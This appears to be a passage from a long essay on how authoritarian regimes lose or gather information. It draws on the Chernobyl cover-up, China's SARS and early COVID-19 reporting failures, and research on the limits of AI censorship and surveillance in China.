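The false reports began within hours. Politburo member Vitalii Vorotnikov wrote in his diary, included in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), that Bryukhanov first reported the fire out and the reactor undamaged. The Ministry of Energy then reported that health officials saw no need to evacuate Pripyat and that the core was cooling, when in fact hardly any of the core was left.

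Bad instruments made it easier to believe this. Most of the available radiation meters read no higher than 3.6 roentgens per hour, and officials reported that limit as if it were a measurement. Near the ruined reactor the true level was thousands of times higher. In *The Chernobyl Notebook*, the nuclear engineer Grigorii Medvedev wrote that the station's civil defence chief, Serafim Vorobyov, fetched a meter that read up to 250 roentgens per hour and found that the radiation exceeded even that in places. According to Medvedev, Bryukhanov told Vorobyov that the meter must be broken. If this account is right, Bryukhanov rejected a warning. His message to Moscow is less clearly a deliberate lie, since he may have been unable to accept what had happened.

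A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, flew in on the day of the accident and soon realised that it was far worse than Moscow had heard. Buses took nearly 50,000 people out of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion. Vladimir Gubarev, a *Pravda* journalist who visited the site, told the Central Committee in a secret letter that the radiation in the town had been obvious within an hour. He found local officials unable to act without orders from Moscow. On 29 April, the Politburo heard that decontamination was primitive and equipment was short, according to the National Security Archive's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986).

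The Soviet public heard nothing until the evening of 28 April. By then Swedish scientists had detected the fallout about 900 miles away and worked out roughly what had happened. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), a second collection of documents, includes a CIA memo showing that the agency also learned of the accident that day, first from Sweden and later from the Soviet announcement.

At the July meeting, Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, asked why the Soviet leadership had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. Iurii Izrael, who headed the weather and radiation monitoring service, replied that he had informed the Ukrainian government by 11:20 on the morning of the accident. Nikolai Sliunkov, the party leader of Belarus, where much of the fallout landed, said his republic had received no such information.

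Secrecy continued after the announcement. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament, copied the minutes of the Politburo's Chernobyl group in 1991. On 8 May 1986 the group recorded that the health ministry was raising the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold. The minutes show that 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment on 12 May. Yaroshinskaya believes the new limits explain why hospitals soon discharged so many patients. In August the group recommended mixing contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat in sausages and tins, and spreading it as widely as possible around the country.

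### Two verdicts from Vienna

In August 1986 the chemist Valerii Legasov presented the official Soviet account to a meeting of experts in Vienna. Nuclear Engineering International describes his account as the basis for the IAEA advisory group's first report, *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, which Soviet specialists helped to prepare. INSAG-1 acknowledged that the reactor had a positive void coefficient but attributed the accident mainly to an unlikely series of violations by the operators. Western nuclear companies readily repeated this explanation because it helped them reassure people at home that their reactors were safe.

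The Soviet leaders already knew that the account their delegation would give in Vienna was incomplete. On 1 May Valentin Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, had written to his director, Anatolii Aleksandrov, that the rods and the void coefficient were at fault rather than the staff. On 9 May Volkov wrote to the country's leaders. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a scientific council that blamed the staff, although his own institute had been the reactor's scientific adviser. Even so, on 3 July Shcherbina told the Politburo that the rods could strengthen the reaction when they began to enter the core. He called the RBMK "potentially dangerous" but still named the operators' mistakes as the main cause. At the Vienna meeting less than two months later, the Soviet delegation did not mention the rod effect.

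Western analysts had difficulty reproducing the published course of the accident with the void coefficient alone, so they looked for another source of reactivity and suggested that the control rods had added it. Soviet experts first acknowledged this effect at another Vienna conference in 1987. That same year, a Soviet court convicted six employees of the station and sentenced Dyatlov to ten years, of which he served about three.

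When the advisory group returned to the accident in 1992, it found that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rule.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule prohibited this, though one should have |
| They used all eight main pumps | No rule prohibited this, though the flow through some pumps was too high |
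| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The rules required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They let the operating margin fall too low | True, but they did not know why it was so dangerous |

The advisory group still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for, and for leaving the emergency cooling off for so long. It also found it "reprehensible" that the rod defect had been known for years and nobody had removed it. More broadly, the group blamed a lack of "safety culture", a term it had coined in 1986 for the attitudes and practices that make safety the first concern of everyone from ministers to operators. In 1992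 it applied this criticism to the whole Soviet nuclear industry. Dyatlov was still dissatisfied, and complained in Nuclear Engineering International that the new report repeated an error about the cooling water that he had pointed out to the agency in 1987.

### Doctrine, secrecy and production

Soviet ideology had little bearing on the design of the graphite rods, and no doctrine required there to be water beneath them. The physicists at Ignalina wrote frankly to one another, and there is no sign that they suffered for reporting their measurements. Peng Dehuai at Lushan and the organisers of the 1937 census, by contrast, were punished for what they reported.

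Official confidence in Soviet technology did play a part. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), Gorbachev recalled a *Pravda* article, signed by Legasov, that held up nuclear energy as a model of safety. He also recalled that Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, had been "gagged" after questioning in 1979 whether nuclear stations should stand in densely populated areas. Dollezhal's published objection was to the stations' location, not the rods, but the episode shows that even a very senior engineer could not keep a public argument going.

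Production pressure is easier to trace. Shcherbina told the Politburo that Bryukhanov received double pay for meeting the electricity quota, and that other employees' pay also depended on output. Soviet nuclear stations had many stoppages, and Chernobyl alone had 104 emergency shutdowns between 1981 and 1985. When Gorbachev asked who was responsible for these, Aleksandr Meshkov of the weapons ministry replied, "This is not our station, it belongs to the Ministry of Energy." His minister, Efim Slavskii, insisted that the RBMK was a good reactor and blamed the people who had run the test.

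Historians differ on how much of the disaster to blame on the Soviet system as a whole. Serhii Plokhy's *Chernobyl* (2018) traces it to flaws in the political system and the nuclear industry that made each other worse. Schmid is more cautious about naming a single cause. She treats operator error, bad design and Soviet mismanagement as competing explanations, each with its own assumptions about how to make a dangerous technology safe.

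Secrecy and divided responsibility probably explain the missing warning better than ideology. Organisations in democracies also neglect known faults under pressure to deliver, as the losses of the space shuttle *Challenger* and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners showed. The dictatorship mattered most because it excluded people who might have caught the mistake. No independent regulator existed, journalists could not have published the Leningrad findings, and operators could not have sued to see them. The political system influenced the delayed announcement and the misleading account given in Vienna much more directly, since by then the leadership was deciding what to conceal.

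### Changes to the other reactors

Fifteen RBMK reactors were running in the Soviet Union before the accident. Within six weeks of it, the authorities had announced the main technical measures to make the remaining ones safer. They ordered extra absorbers for the cores, at least 30 at first and later 80 or more, and raised the minimum operating margin from 15 rods to 30. They also had the rods' upper stops reset so that most rods always reached 1.2 metres into the core, where they would begin to absorb neutrons at once.

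More expensive changes followed. Engineers replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water at the bottom and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They added a separate system of 24 fast rods that could remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds, much like the one the Kurchatov Institute had asked for in 1976. Fuel with 2.4% of the fissile isotope uranium-235, up from 2%, compensated for the extra absorbers. Operators got a numerical display of the margin in the control room and needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection. New rules prohibited steady operation below 700 megawatts.

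The advisory group relied on Soviet officials for much of this information, but the changes seem to have worked. No RBMK has had a comparable accident since, and several were still producing electricity in Russia in the 2020s. The government accepted that the changes would make the reactors less economical. Shcherbina also proposed that the government finish the six RBMK units then under construction and start no new stations of that type.

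The Soviet system could therefore learn, and did so fairly quickly once it had decided to act. Shteynberg's commission found that engineers had known about all the defects of the control and protection system before 1986 and had already proposed ways to remove them, so there was little left to discover.

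## Wuhan 2019: an alert system built to bypass local officials

Chinese officials concealed the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, so in 2004 the government opened a computer network through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. When the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 began spreading in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals there told local health offices instead, and the head of the national disease control centre learned of the outbreak from social media.

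By 2019 China was far less dogmatic than it had been under Mao. It had excellent virologists, and reporting a new virus contradicted no party doctrine. But officials still feared embarrassing their superiors, and political repression under Xi Jinping had made them more cautious. Wuhan is therefore a test of whether a direct reporting channel helps when superiors may still punish people for reports that are ideologically acceptable.

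### SARS and the top-secret report

The first known SARS patient fell ill in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. According to a chapter in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the first expert report reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January 2003 marked "top secret", and for three days nobody with the authority to open it was available. The bureau then alerted the province's hospitals, but most of their staff had left for the Chinese New Year. Secrecy rules classified every outbreak until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who mentioned the disease risked punishment for leaking state secrets.

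By March the disease was spreading in Beijing, where the national parliament was meeting. The city authorities hid the number of cases from the party leadership and the public, and military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April the cabinet, relying on a ministry briefing, declared SARS under effective control. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, emailed two television stations to accuse the health minister of lying. Neither followed it up, but *Time* magazine did. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and the ministry announced nine times as many confirmed cases as the day before, according to Chan, Chen and Xu (2010), in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*.

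### A direct line to Beijing

Until the end of 2003, case figures had to pass through every level of government before they reached the ministry. This took 30 to 40 days when local offices still sent the figures by post, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. The new network let officials in Beijing see individual cases within hours of a diagnosis. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* reports that the network cost 730 million yuan and by 2014 covered 98% of health facilities at county level and above.

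The alert network worked fairly well for listed diseases. In November 2019, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases, according to a New York Times investigation republished in 2020 by the NZ Herald. The agency's director, Gao Fu, had said earlier that year that there would never be another SARS incident, thanks to the network.

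A new disease is not on any list, so the designers added a category called "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (unknown cause). A patient qualified if they had a fever above 38°C, pneumonia visible on a scan, a normal or low white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of treatment. But doctors could not report these cases as directly as listed diseases. They had to convince a supervisor, who then had to convince a director, who took the case to a committee of hospital experts that decided whether to enter it.

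In 2016, researchers from China CDC and the US CDC checked how well this worked. For three months, surveillance officers went through admissions at two hospitals in Anhui province. They found 335 patients who met the definition, none of whom the hospitals had reported to the national system (Xiang, Song et al., 2019, *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*). When the officers asked why, doctors said in 76% of the interviews that they had not known the category existed, and in 53% that they did not understand the definition.

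Xiang and colleagues calculated that if every Chinese hospital followed the rules, the network would receive hundreds of thousands of such cases a year, far more than laboratories could test. During a bird flu outbreak in 2013, the authorities let doctors skip the expert committee. Doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, more than in the previous ten years, and the authorities soon restored the committee because of the strain on laboratories.

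Even without political interference, ignorance and overload could therefore explain why Wuhan's hospitals entered nothing into the alert system in early December 2019, but not why entries were still missing at the end of the month. By then, doctors had recognised the danger and were telling officials about it.

### The last days of December

*A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), adapted from a book by the political scientist Dali Yang, dates the first officially recorded case to 8 December. On 27 December a company in Guangzhou, Vision Medicals, identified a new coronavirus in a sample from Wuhan Central Hospital and alerted Wuhan officials. The same day Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor at another hospital, raised the alarm about three patients from one family, none of whom had a known connection with the Huanan Seafood Market, where many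 other early patients worked. Two days later her hospital reported seven cases to the city and provincial health commissions.

Local disease control offices had counted 25 cases by 30 December. Instead of using the national network, the city health commission ordered hospitals to report their cases to it and forbade them to release information without approval. Someone leaked the orders online that day. Gao Fu saw the news late in the evening and sent a team, which reached Wuhan the next morning. On 31 December the city announced 27 cases, and the government informed the World Health Organization (WHO).

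Doctors had meanwhile begun to warn one another. On 30 December Ai Fen, a senior doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, shared a patient's test report with colleagues. It reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, who passed it on to former classmates. On 1 January the police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak, and national television repeated the news the next day. The police then summoned Li, who signed a letter of reprimand dated 3 January. According to the China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020), the letter called his messages "illegal".

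Li died of COVID-19 on 7 February, and his death caused widespread public anger. In March, a team from the National Supervisory Commission, an anti-corruption body, concluded that the summons had not been appropriate and urged the police to revoke the reprimand. The state newspaper China Daily reported this in *Li Wenliang police summons 'not appropriate', special investigation says* (Cui, 2020). The China Media Project saw the inquiry as an attempt to claim Li for the party.

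### Counting only the market's patients

The first investigators, from Wuhan and the province, defined a case as a pneumonia patient who had been exposed to the market, or a member of such a patient's family. The city's rules from 3 January were similar, requiring either a visit to the market or close contact with a patient who had been there. Because the city had closed the market two days earlier and people infected at third or fourth hand did not qualify, the official count was bound to fall towards zero even if the virus was spreading freely elsewhere.

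The definition may not have been meant to deceive. SARS had come from market animals, and most of the first known patients had some link to Huanan. Dali Yang told the journalist Andrew Peaple, in *Dali Yang* (2024), that some leading experts also feared a broader definition would produce too many suspected cases in the middle of the flu season. Their attempt to avoid that bias introduced a different one.

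Other obstacles to reporting are harder to explain as scientific caution. On 3 January a district disease control official told Wuhan Central Hospital to wait for word from superiors before reporting this disease. Yanzhong Huang's *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* describes how, from 12 January, a case needed confirmation by city and provincial experts and then approval from the provincial health commission. On 9 January staff at Zhongnan Hospital had entered two cases directly into the national network. The system confirmed receipt, but the cases then disappeared. Huang cites a report by the magazine Caixin that provincial health authorities had deleted them.

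The gap between internal knowledge and public statements grew during these weeks.

| Date | Inside hospitals and government | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Wuhan officials know that a laboratory has found a SARS-like virus | The city announces 27 cases of viral pneumonia and does not mention a new coronavirus |
| 5 January | A Shanghai laboratory warns the National Health Commission that the virus is probably infectious | The city announces 59 cases and says there is no clear evidence of human transmission |
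| 11 January | At least two Wuhan hospitals have infected staff | The city confirms 41 cases and says it has found no new patients since 3 January |
| 15 January | Beijing has told the provinces to prepare for a pandemic | Officials say the risk of sustained human transmission is low |
| 18 January | New confidential instructions admit that the outbreak is spreading | The city announces four new cases, and 40,000 families share a New Year banquet |

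### Who kept the cases out

The Associated Press investigation *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020) used internal bulletins to show that China CDC registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January. The reporters could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them. China CDC officials have said that Wuhan used the network between 3 and 10 January. According to Huang, direct reporting then stopped working until 24 January. These accounts are difficult to reconcile, and only the network's records could settle the matter.

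Many people suspect the silence had to do with politics. Wuhan held its annual political meetings from 6 to 10 January, and Hubei province held its own from 11 to 17 January. The city announced its first new cases in the early hours of the 18th. Yang thinks nobody needed to give an order, since officials and newspapers knew that bad news was unwelcome at that time of year. But test kits had reached Hubei on 16 January, and Beijing had just relaxed the criteria for confirming a case, so the count would probably have risen then anyway.

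Huang holds local officials mainly responsible, partly because the party dismissed the leaders of Wuhan and Hubei but nobody senior in Beijing. This is weak evidence, because the central leadership decided whom to dismiss. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said he could disclose information only with authorisation from above. The National Health Commission had also forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without its permission. On 19 January the commission and the local authorities each issued a statement praising their own work and pointing out the other's responsibility.

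Local disease control centres answer to the health commission of their own city or province, not to China CDC. The network bypassed these commissions electronically, but the doctors and officials who had to enter the cases still worked under them.

### What Beijing knew

Xi has said he gave instructions about the outbreak at a meeting of the party's top leaders on 7 January. The official account published at the time did not mention the outbreak, and the instructions remain secret. Huang infers from leaks and later events that Xi wanted officials to contain the disease without spoiling the New Year holiday.

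The following week is better documented. On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo that the Associated Press obtained, he called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, said that clusters of cases suggested human transmission was possible, and told every region to prepare for a pandemic. The commission then sent out 63 pages of instructions and forbade officials to publish them. On 15 January Li Qun, who was helping to lead the emergency response, told state television that the risk of sustained transmission was low.

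Ma suspected human transmission but did not yet have proof, so Beijing knew less than the memo might suggest. Even so, it clearly withheld a warning during the six days before the public announcement. Doctors outside the confidential network and travellers preparing for the holiday could have used the information the provinces already had.

The proof came largely from outsiders. By 12 January a team led by the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung of the University of Hong Kong had found the virus in six members of a family in Shenzhen, including one who had not been to Wuhan. Yuen told Caixin that he had informed disease control centres at every level, but his cases did not appear in China CDC's bulletins. A few days later he sent Gao Fu an urgent message and was invited to join a new expert team.

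Two earlier teams had found no clear sign of human-to-human transmission. The second had spent several days in Wuhan without hearing about the infected hospital staff, and its leader caught the virus. When the third team visited on 19 January, doctors answered its questions from a prepared script. But Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist known for his work on SARS, had heard more from former students in the city. He kept asking and learned that one patient had infected 14 health workers. The team flew to Beijing that evening and briefed the government the next morning. On the evening of 20 January, Zhong confirmed human-to-human transmission on national television. Wuhan went into lockdown three days later.

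### What an earlier response might have saved

Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* appraises a widely cited estimate of how much the delay increased cases. The modellers simulated infection within and between Chinese cities, using mobile phone data to estimate how people moved and how much their contacts fell after the lockdown. In their simulations, starting China's control measures one week earlier reduced cases by 66%, two weeks earlier by 86% and three weeks earlier by 95%.

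The figures follow from rapid growth. If infections roughly triple each week, acting one week earlier leaves about a third as many (a 67% reduction), two weeks a ninth (89%) and three weeks a twenty-seventh (96%). *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* reports somewhat smaller reductions from a second model, with both cases and deaths falling by 57% for one week and 93% for three.

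Johns Hopkins pointed out that the first model assumes detected patients infect nobody else, and implies that China found over half of all infections, which is probably too high. A bigger limitation for the question of reporting is that the model moves the entire response forward, including travel bans and closures. No government would have sealed off a city of over ten million people because of 27 pneumonia cases, so honest reporting would probably have helped less than the model suggests. Yang accepts that an immediate lockdown was unrealistic, but argues that merely mentioning a SARS-like virus would have persuaded most people in Wuhan to wear masks, because they remembered 2003.

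### Uncertainty, the genome and slow democracies

China's defenders have some good arguments. In early January nobody knew how easily the virus spread, and officials in Wuhan seem to have expected it to die out like earlier bird flu infections. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, warned that false alarms damage health officials' credibility. Ray Yip, a former head of the American CDC's office in China, thought the government had been "doing the right thing" even if it had not said the right thing.

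Chinese scientists also identified the virus in less than two weeks, compared with more than four months for SARS, and its genome was public by 11 January. The government deserves only part of the credit. The Associated Press reported in *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) that a state laboratory in Wuhan had decoded the genome by 2 January but could not publish it. Commission officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to make sure that several laboratories agreed. Zhang Yongzhen, who led the Shanghai laboratory that had warned the commission, made the genome public by posting it on a website for virologists. The authorities later ordered his laboratory to close for "rectification".

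Other governments had the essential warning after 20 January, and many of them wasted it. The United States had almost two months to prepare, but its president dismissed the danger and its first test kits were faulty. WHO waited until 30 January to declare an international emergency, although an independent panel later judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria on 22 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Earlier reports from Wuhan would have given these governments more time, but they might not have used it.

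### Bulletins, petitions, police and inspectors

Authoritarian rulers have other ways to find out what their officials hide. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), Martin Dimitrov examines those that communist governments in Europe and China developed, and argues that they can ease the dictator's dilemma. He distinguishes channels that inform a regime of open discontent after it erupts from more sophisticated ones that let it anticipate trouble. Dimitrov studies discontent, however, and channels that detect it well may be poor at detecting a virus.

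One such channel is the internal bulletins that reporters at Xinhua, the state news agency, write for officials only. The bulletins cover subjects such as accidents and corruption that censors keep out of the newspapers. A senior leader can start an investigation by writing a note in the margin. The bulletins work best when the reporter answers to editors in Beijing and local people are willing to talk. Doctors are less likely to talk after seeing colleagues denounced on television. Because the bulletins are secret, a leader may learn of a danger that no one else is warned about.

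Petitions come from outside the hierarchy. Chinese citizens can write to or visit complaints offices, and they have reason to do so as long as they expect help rather than punishment. This can give the leadership a fairly good picture of unpaid wages or seized land, since the victims know they have been wronged. But few people in Wuhan could have known in December that their pneumonia was new, so petitions were unlikely to reveal the outbreak. Local officials also have an incentive to stop petitioners from reaching Beijing, where complaints count against them.

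Within days, police in Wuhan had traced private messages in which doctors warned of a SARS-like disease. This information should have been useful to any health official, but the police's job was to prevent disorder, so they punished the senders without finding out whether the warning was true.

Inspection teams can check local officials' reports against what they see for themselves, as the Soviet party control commission did when it investigated plan fraud. The three teams in Wuhan suggest that this works when inspectors have their own sources and are hard for local officials to pressure. The first two teams depended on their hosts for information. The third had Yuen's results and Zhong's private contacts, and its members were too eminent and lived too far away for Wuhan's officials to intimidate.

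A local doctor or official is much more exposed. A report usually reveals who made it, and the superior it embarrasses will still control promotions after the inspectors leave. An early warning may also be wrong. If it is right and the government acts in time, little happens and the warning looks exaggerated. Collecting data automatically, from hospital records or AI systems, could spare the first person in the chain from having to decide whether to report, but it would not stop a higher official from deleting the entry.

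Yang told Peaple that the problem in Wuhan was political and that China's post-SARS technocratic solution had failed. China has since placed its national disease control centre under a new national administration. According to Yang, matching reforms of local government had not yet been made as of 2024, and local authorities still had reasons to hide an outbreak.

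## Censorship software trained on censored speech

China's disease alert network failed in Wuhan partly because it relied on frightened people to enter cases. Software can scan what millions of citizens write, recognise their faces and track their movements, so AI seems to offer rulers a way to get information without needing officials to report bad news. But people who fear punishment also change what they write, so a government that trains AI on their words may learn little about what they think.

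### Harari's claim

In a 2018 article for *The Atlantic*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn an old weakness of dictatorships, the desire to concentrate information and power, into their "decisive advantage in the 21st century". The Soviet Union gathered information and made decisions in one place, and nobody there could process the information well enough to run a modern economy. Democracies spread the work among many people and did better. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, might remove this limit because it generally improves with more data. In Harari's example, a government that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA scanned and to share their medical records would gain a large lead in genetics over countries that protect privacy.

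The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022, and Farrell (2023) sums up their case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. When a figure affects officials' careers, they manipulate it, and software that learns from the figure reproduces the manipulation. Machine learning can also reinforce its own errors. For example, if software sends extra police to a district because officers recorded many offences there, the extra officers will record still more, and the next version of the software will rate the district as even more dangerous. Journalists, academics and defence lawyers can expose this loop in a democracy, but far fewer people can safely do so in a dictatorship, so a ruler who trusts the software could end up more deluded than one who had none.

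Farrell concedes that the 2022 article offered plausible claims rather than tested ones. Harari's article was just as speculative.

### Ten million Weibo posts

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Purdue University political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the dispute. Purdue lists the paper as forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Yang argues that dictatorships have an "authoritarian data problem". People living under repression avoid saying what they think, so their posts contain fewer examples of the dissent that the regime wants its software to detect. More repression should therefore make the software perform worse.

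According to Farrell, Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a model that a Chinese social media company had built for that purpose. This let him approximate the software that Chinese censors use, which outsiders can seldom do. He found that AI became less accurate at picking out posts to censor as prior censorship and repression increased. Accuracy fell further during political crises, when people began to write things they had previously kept to themselves.

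Yang then tried to repair the software with more data. Adding posts from Chinese platforms barely improved its accuracy, but adding Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects improved it significantly, because their writers had not been censoring themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows why such software struggles in a crisis. Suppose that 10,000 posts on an ordinary day include 20 critical ones, all in coded language. Crude software that passed every post as harmless would be right 99.8% of the time. In a crisis people become less cautious, and 1,000 of the next 10,000 posts criticise the government openly. The same software is now right only 90% of the time and misses all 1,000 critical posts. Training it on ten times as many posts from ordinary days would provide 200 critical examples, but they would all be in the old coded language. Real censorship software is much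 better, but it also struggles with language that hardly anyone used before the crisis.

An episode from September 2025 shows that Chinese censorship extends to private messages but can be slow to act. At a military parade in Beijing, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, reports that discussion of the exchange surged on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. Soon afterward, a private joke about immortality sent over the messaging app WeChat failed to reach the intended colleague. Law notes that Chinese platforms still employ people to judge ambiguous posts after software screens them.

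Foreign data may help less than Farrell's account of the experiment suggests. Law notes that the puns and euphemisms common on Weibo differ from the way people write on Western platforms, and he cites research in which outside data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Both findings can be true, since foreign posts could improve the software considerably and still leave it worse than it would be in a free country. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that they do not give the censors more examples of coded language.

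*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes this as one half of a two-way exchange: data from democracies improves AI built for repression, while propaganda and censorship affect AI built in democracies. Modern language models have probably made it easier for repressive regimes to benefit from foreign data. Developers train these models on text from all over the world, so a censor who adapts one starts with a model that has already processed a great deal of uncensored Chinese. Yang's results on domestic data therefore apply most strongly to a regime that refuses to use foreign text or leaves little criticism in its training data.

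Chinese censorship software may be useful for profiling users and sorting information as well as for deciding what to delete. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied a system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sells. Its decisions differed from those of human censors, and profiling and sorting were its main strength.

### Critics who keep quiet

Yang measured how well software censors posts. Censoring posts is easier than working out what the public believes, because a censor only has to recognise written criticism, while a ruler who wants to know how many people are angry also has to count those who write nothing.

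Suppose that 30% of the population oppose a policy, but only one in thirty of these opponents dares to say so online. Software that classifies every post correctly will find that 1% of people are critical. With a random sample of 10,000 people, the typical sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points, and with a million people it falls to 0.01. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it is still 29 points too low. To correct it, the ruler would have to know what share of critics speak out. A ruler who guesses one in ten will infer that 10% are opposed. The leader in the earlier harvest example had the same problem with flattering reports.

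Self-censorship is widespread in China. In a survey described in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% of 523 respondents admitted to some self-censorship on Chinese social media. Their reasons included avoiding deletion, account loss and a police summons. They were more careful when reposting than when commenting. The survey does not measure how much opinion this conceals, and people who worry about the police may also be wary of surveys.

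Hostility from other users can also silence people, as fear of the state does. SCCEI's *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on China's economy, examines what happened after Weibo began to display users' locations. Comments on local issues by people from other provinces fell by 93%, from 6.10 to 0.42 per post. The researchers attribute this mainly to hostile replies from users who told outsiders to mind their own province. Anyone following a local scandal on Weibo afterwards would have heard much less from people whom the local authorities could not easily reach.

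Governments can learn what people think from sources other than public statements. Farrell mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. The authorities could also analyse private messages, web searches and purchases, where people tend to be less guarded. This possibility is probably the best remaining argument for Harari's view, because somebody who would never post a complaint about a bank may still search for news of its collapse. Such monitoring works only until people realise that the state is watching these channels too. Jennifer Pan, who has studied Chinese censorship for many years, told the political scientist Rory Truex in an interview that it is still unknown whether AI makes such regimes better at processing information.

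### False alarms and missed threats

A regime may care less about public opinion than about finding the few people who could organise against it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that using AI to find them creates a "calibration dilemma" for rulers. Software that rates how dangerous people are needs a threshold above which the police investigate. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment causes resentment.

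Their own example is a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It should catch nearly all ten, but it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a real threat. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two use invented error rates to illustrate what happens as the authorities raise the threshold.

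| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of suspects who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 10 | about 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| High | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

In a country of 1.4 billion people, the low threshold would flag 14 million innocent citizens. Human investigators could check them, but this would take so long that the government would lose the speed it bought the software for.

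Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would produce a single false alarm in their example, and two 99% accurate tests with unrelated errors would reduce the 10,000 innocent suspects to 100. Their other arguments give stronger reasons to doubt that any government could achieve such accuracy. Opponents are so rare that the software has few examples to learn from, and they change their habits once they know what it looks for. A second test that uses the same phone records as the first will repeat many of its mistakes. Local officials also adjust the inputs, hiding incidents when Beijing wants stability and inflating threats when it wants vigilance, and private suppliers exaggerate how reliable their systems are.

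The dilemma also depends on how much a government minds punishing the innocent. After the Lushan conference, the Chinese Communist Party labelled millions of officials as rightists, most of them wrongly. The party accepted these false alarms, and the fear they caused helped keep everyone else quiet. A government like this would set a low threshold for flagging speech, and would learn even less from its people because more of them would be afraid to speak.

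Anastasopoulos and Lian's modern example is China's "Health Code", a phone-based system from the COVID-19 pandemic that assigned each person a green, yellow or red status. A red code could confine someone at home, often without explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. That November, people in many cities demonstrated against the lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December, Beijing abruptly lifted most restrictions, while police pursued some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such sudden swings "threshold whiplash".

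The episode fits the theory only loosely. The Health Code tracked possible exposure to a virus and did not try to predict dissent, and the lockdowns probably angered far more people than mistaken codes did. The Henan case is more revealing because it follows a familiar pattern. Local officials entered a false status to protect themselves, so anyone in Beijing who looked at the figures would have seen people at risk of infection.

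### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence that AI does help autocrats comes from facial recognition. Beraja, Kao, David Yang and Yuchtman (2023), whose paper is also called *AI-tocracy*, combined records of Chinese police agencies' purchases of facial-recognition software with a database of local unrest. They found that police agencies bought more of the software after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. To separate the software's effect from other differences between places, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police had bought more of the software.

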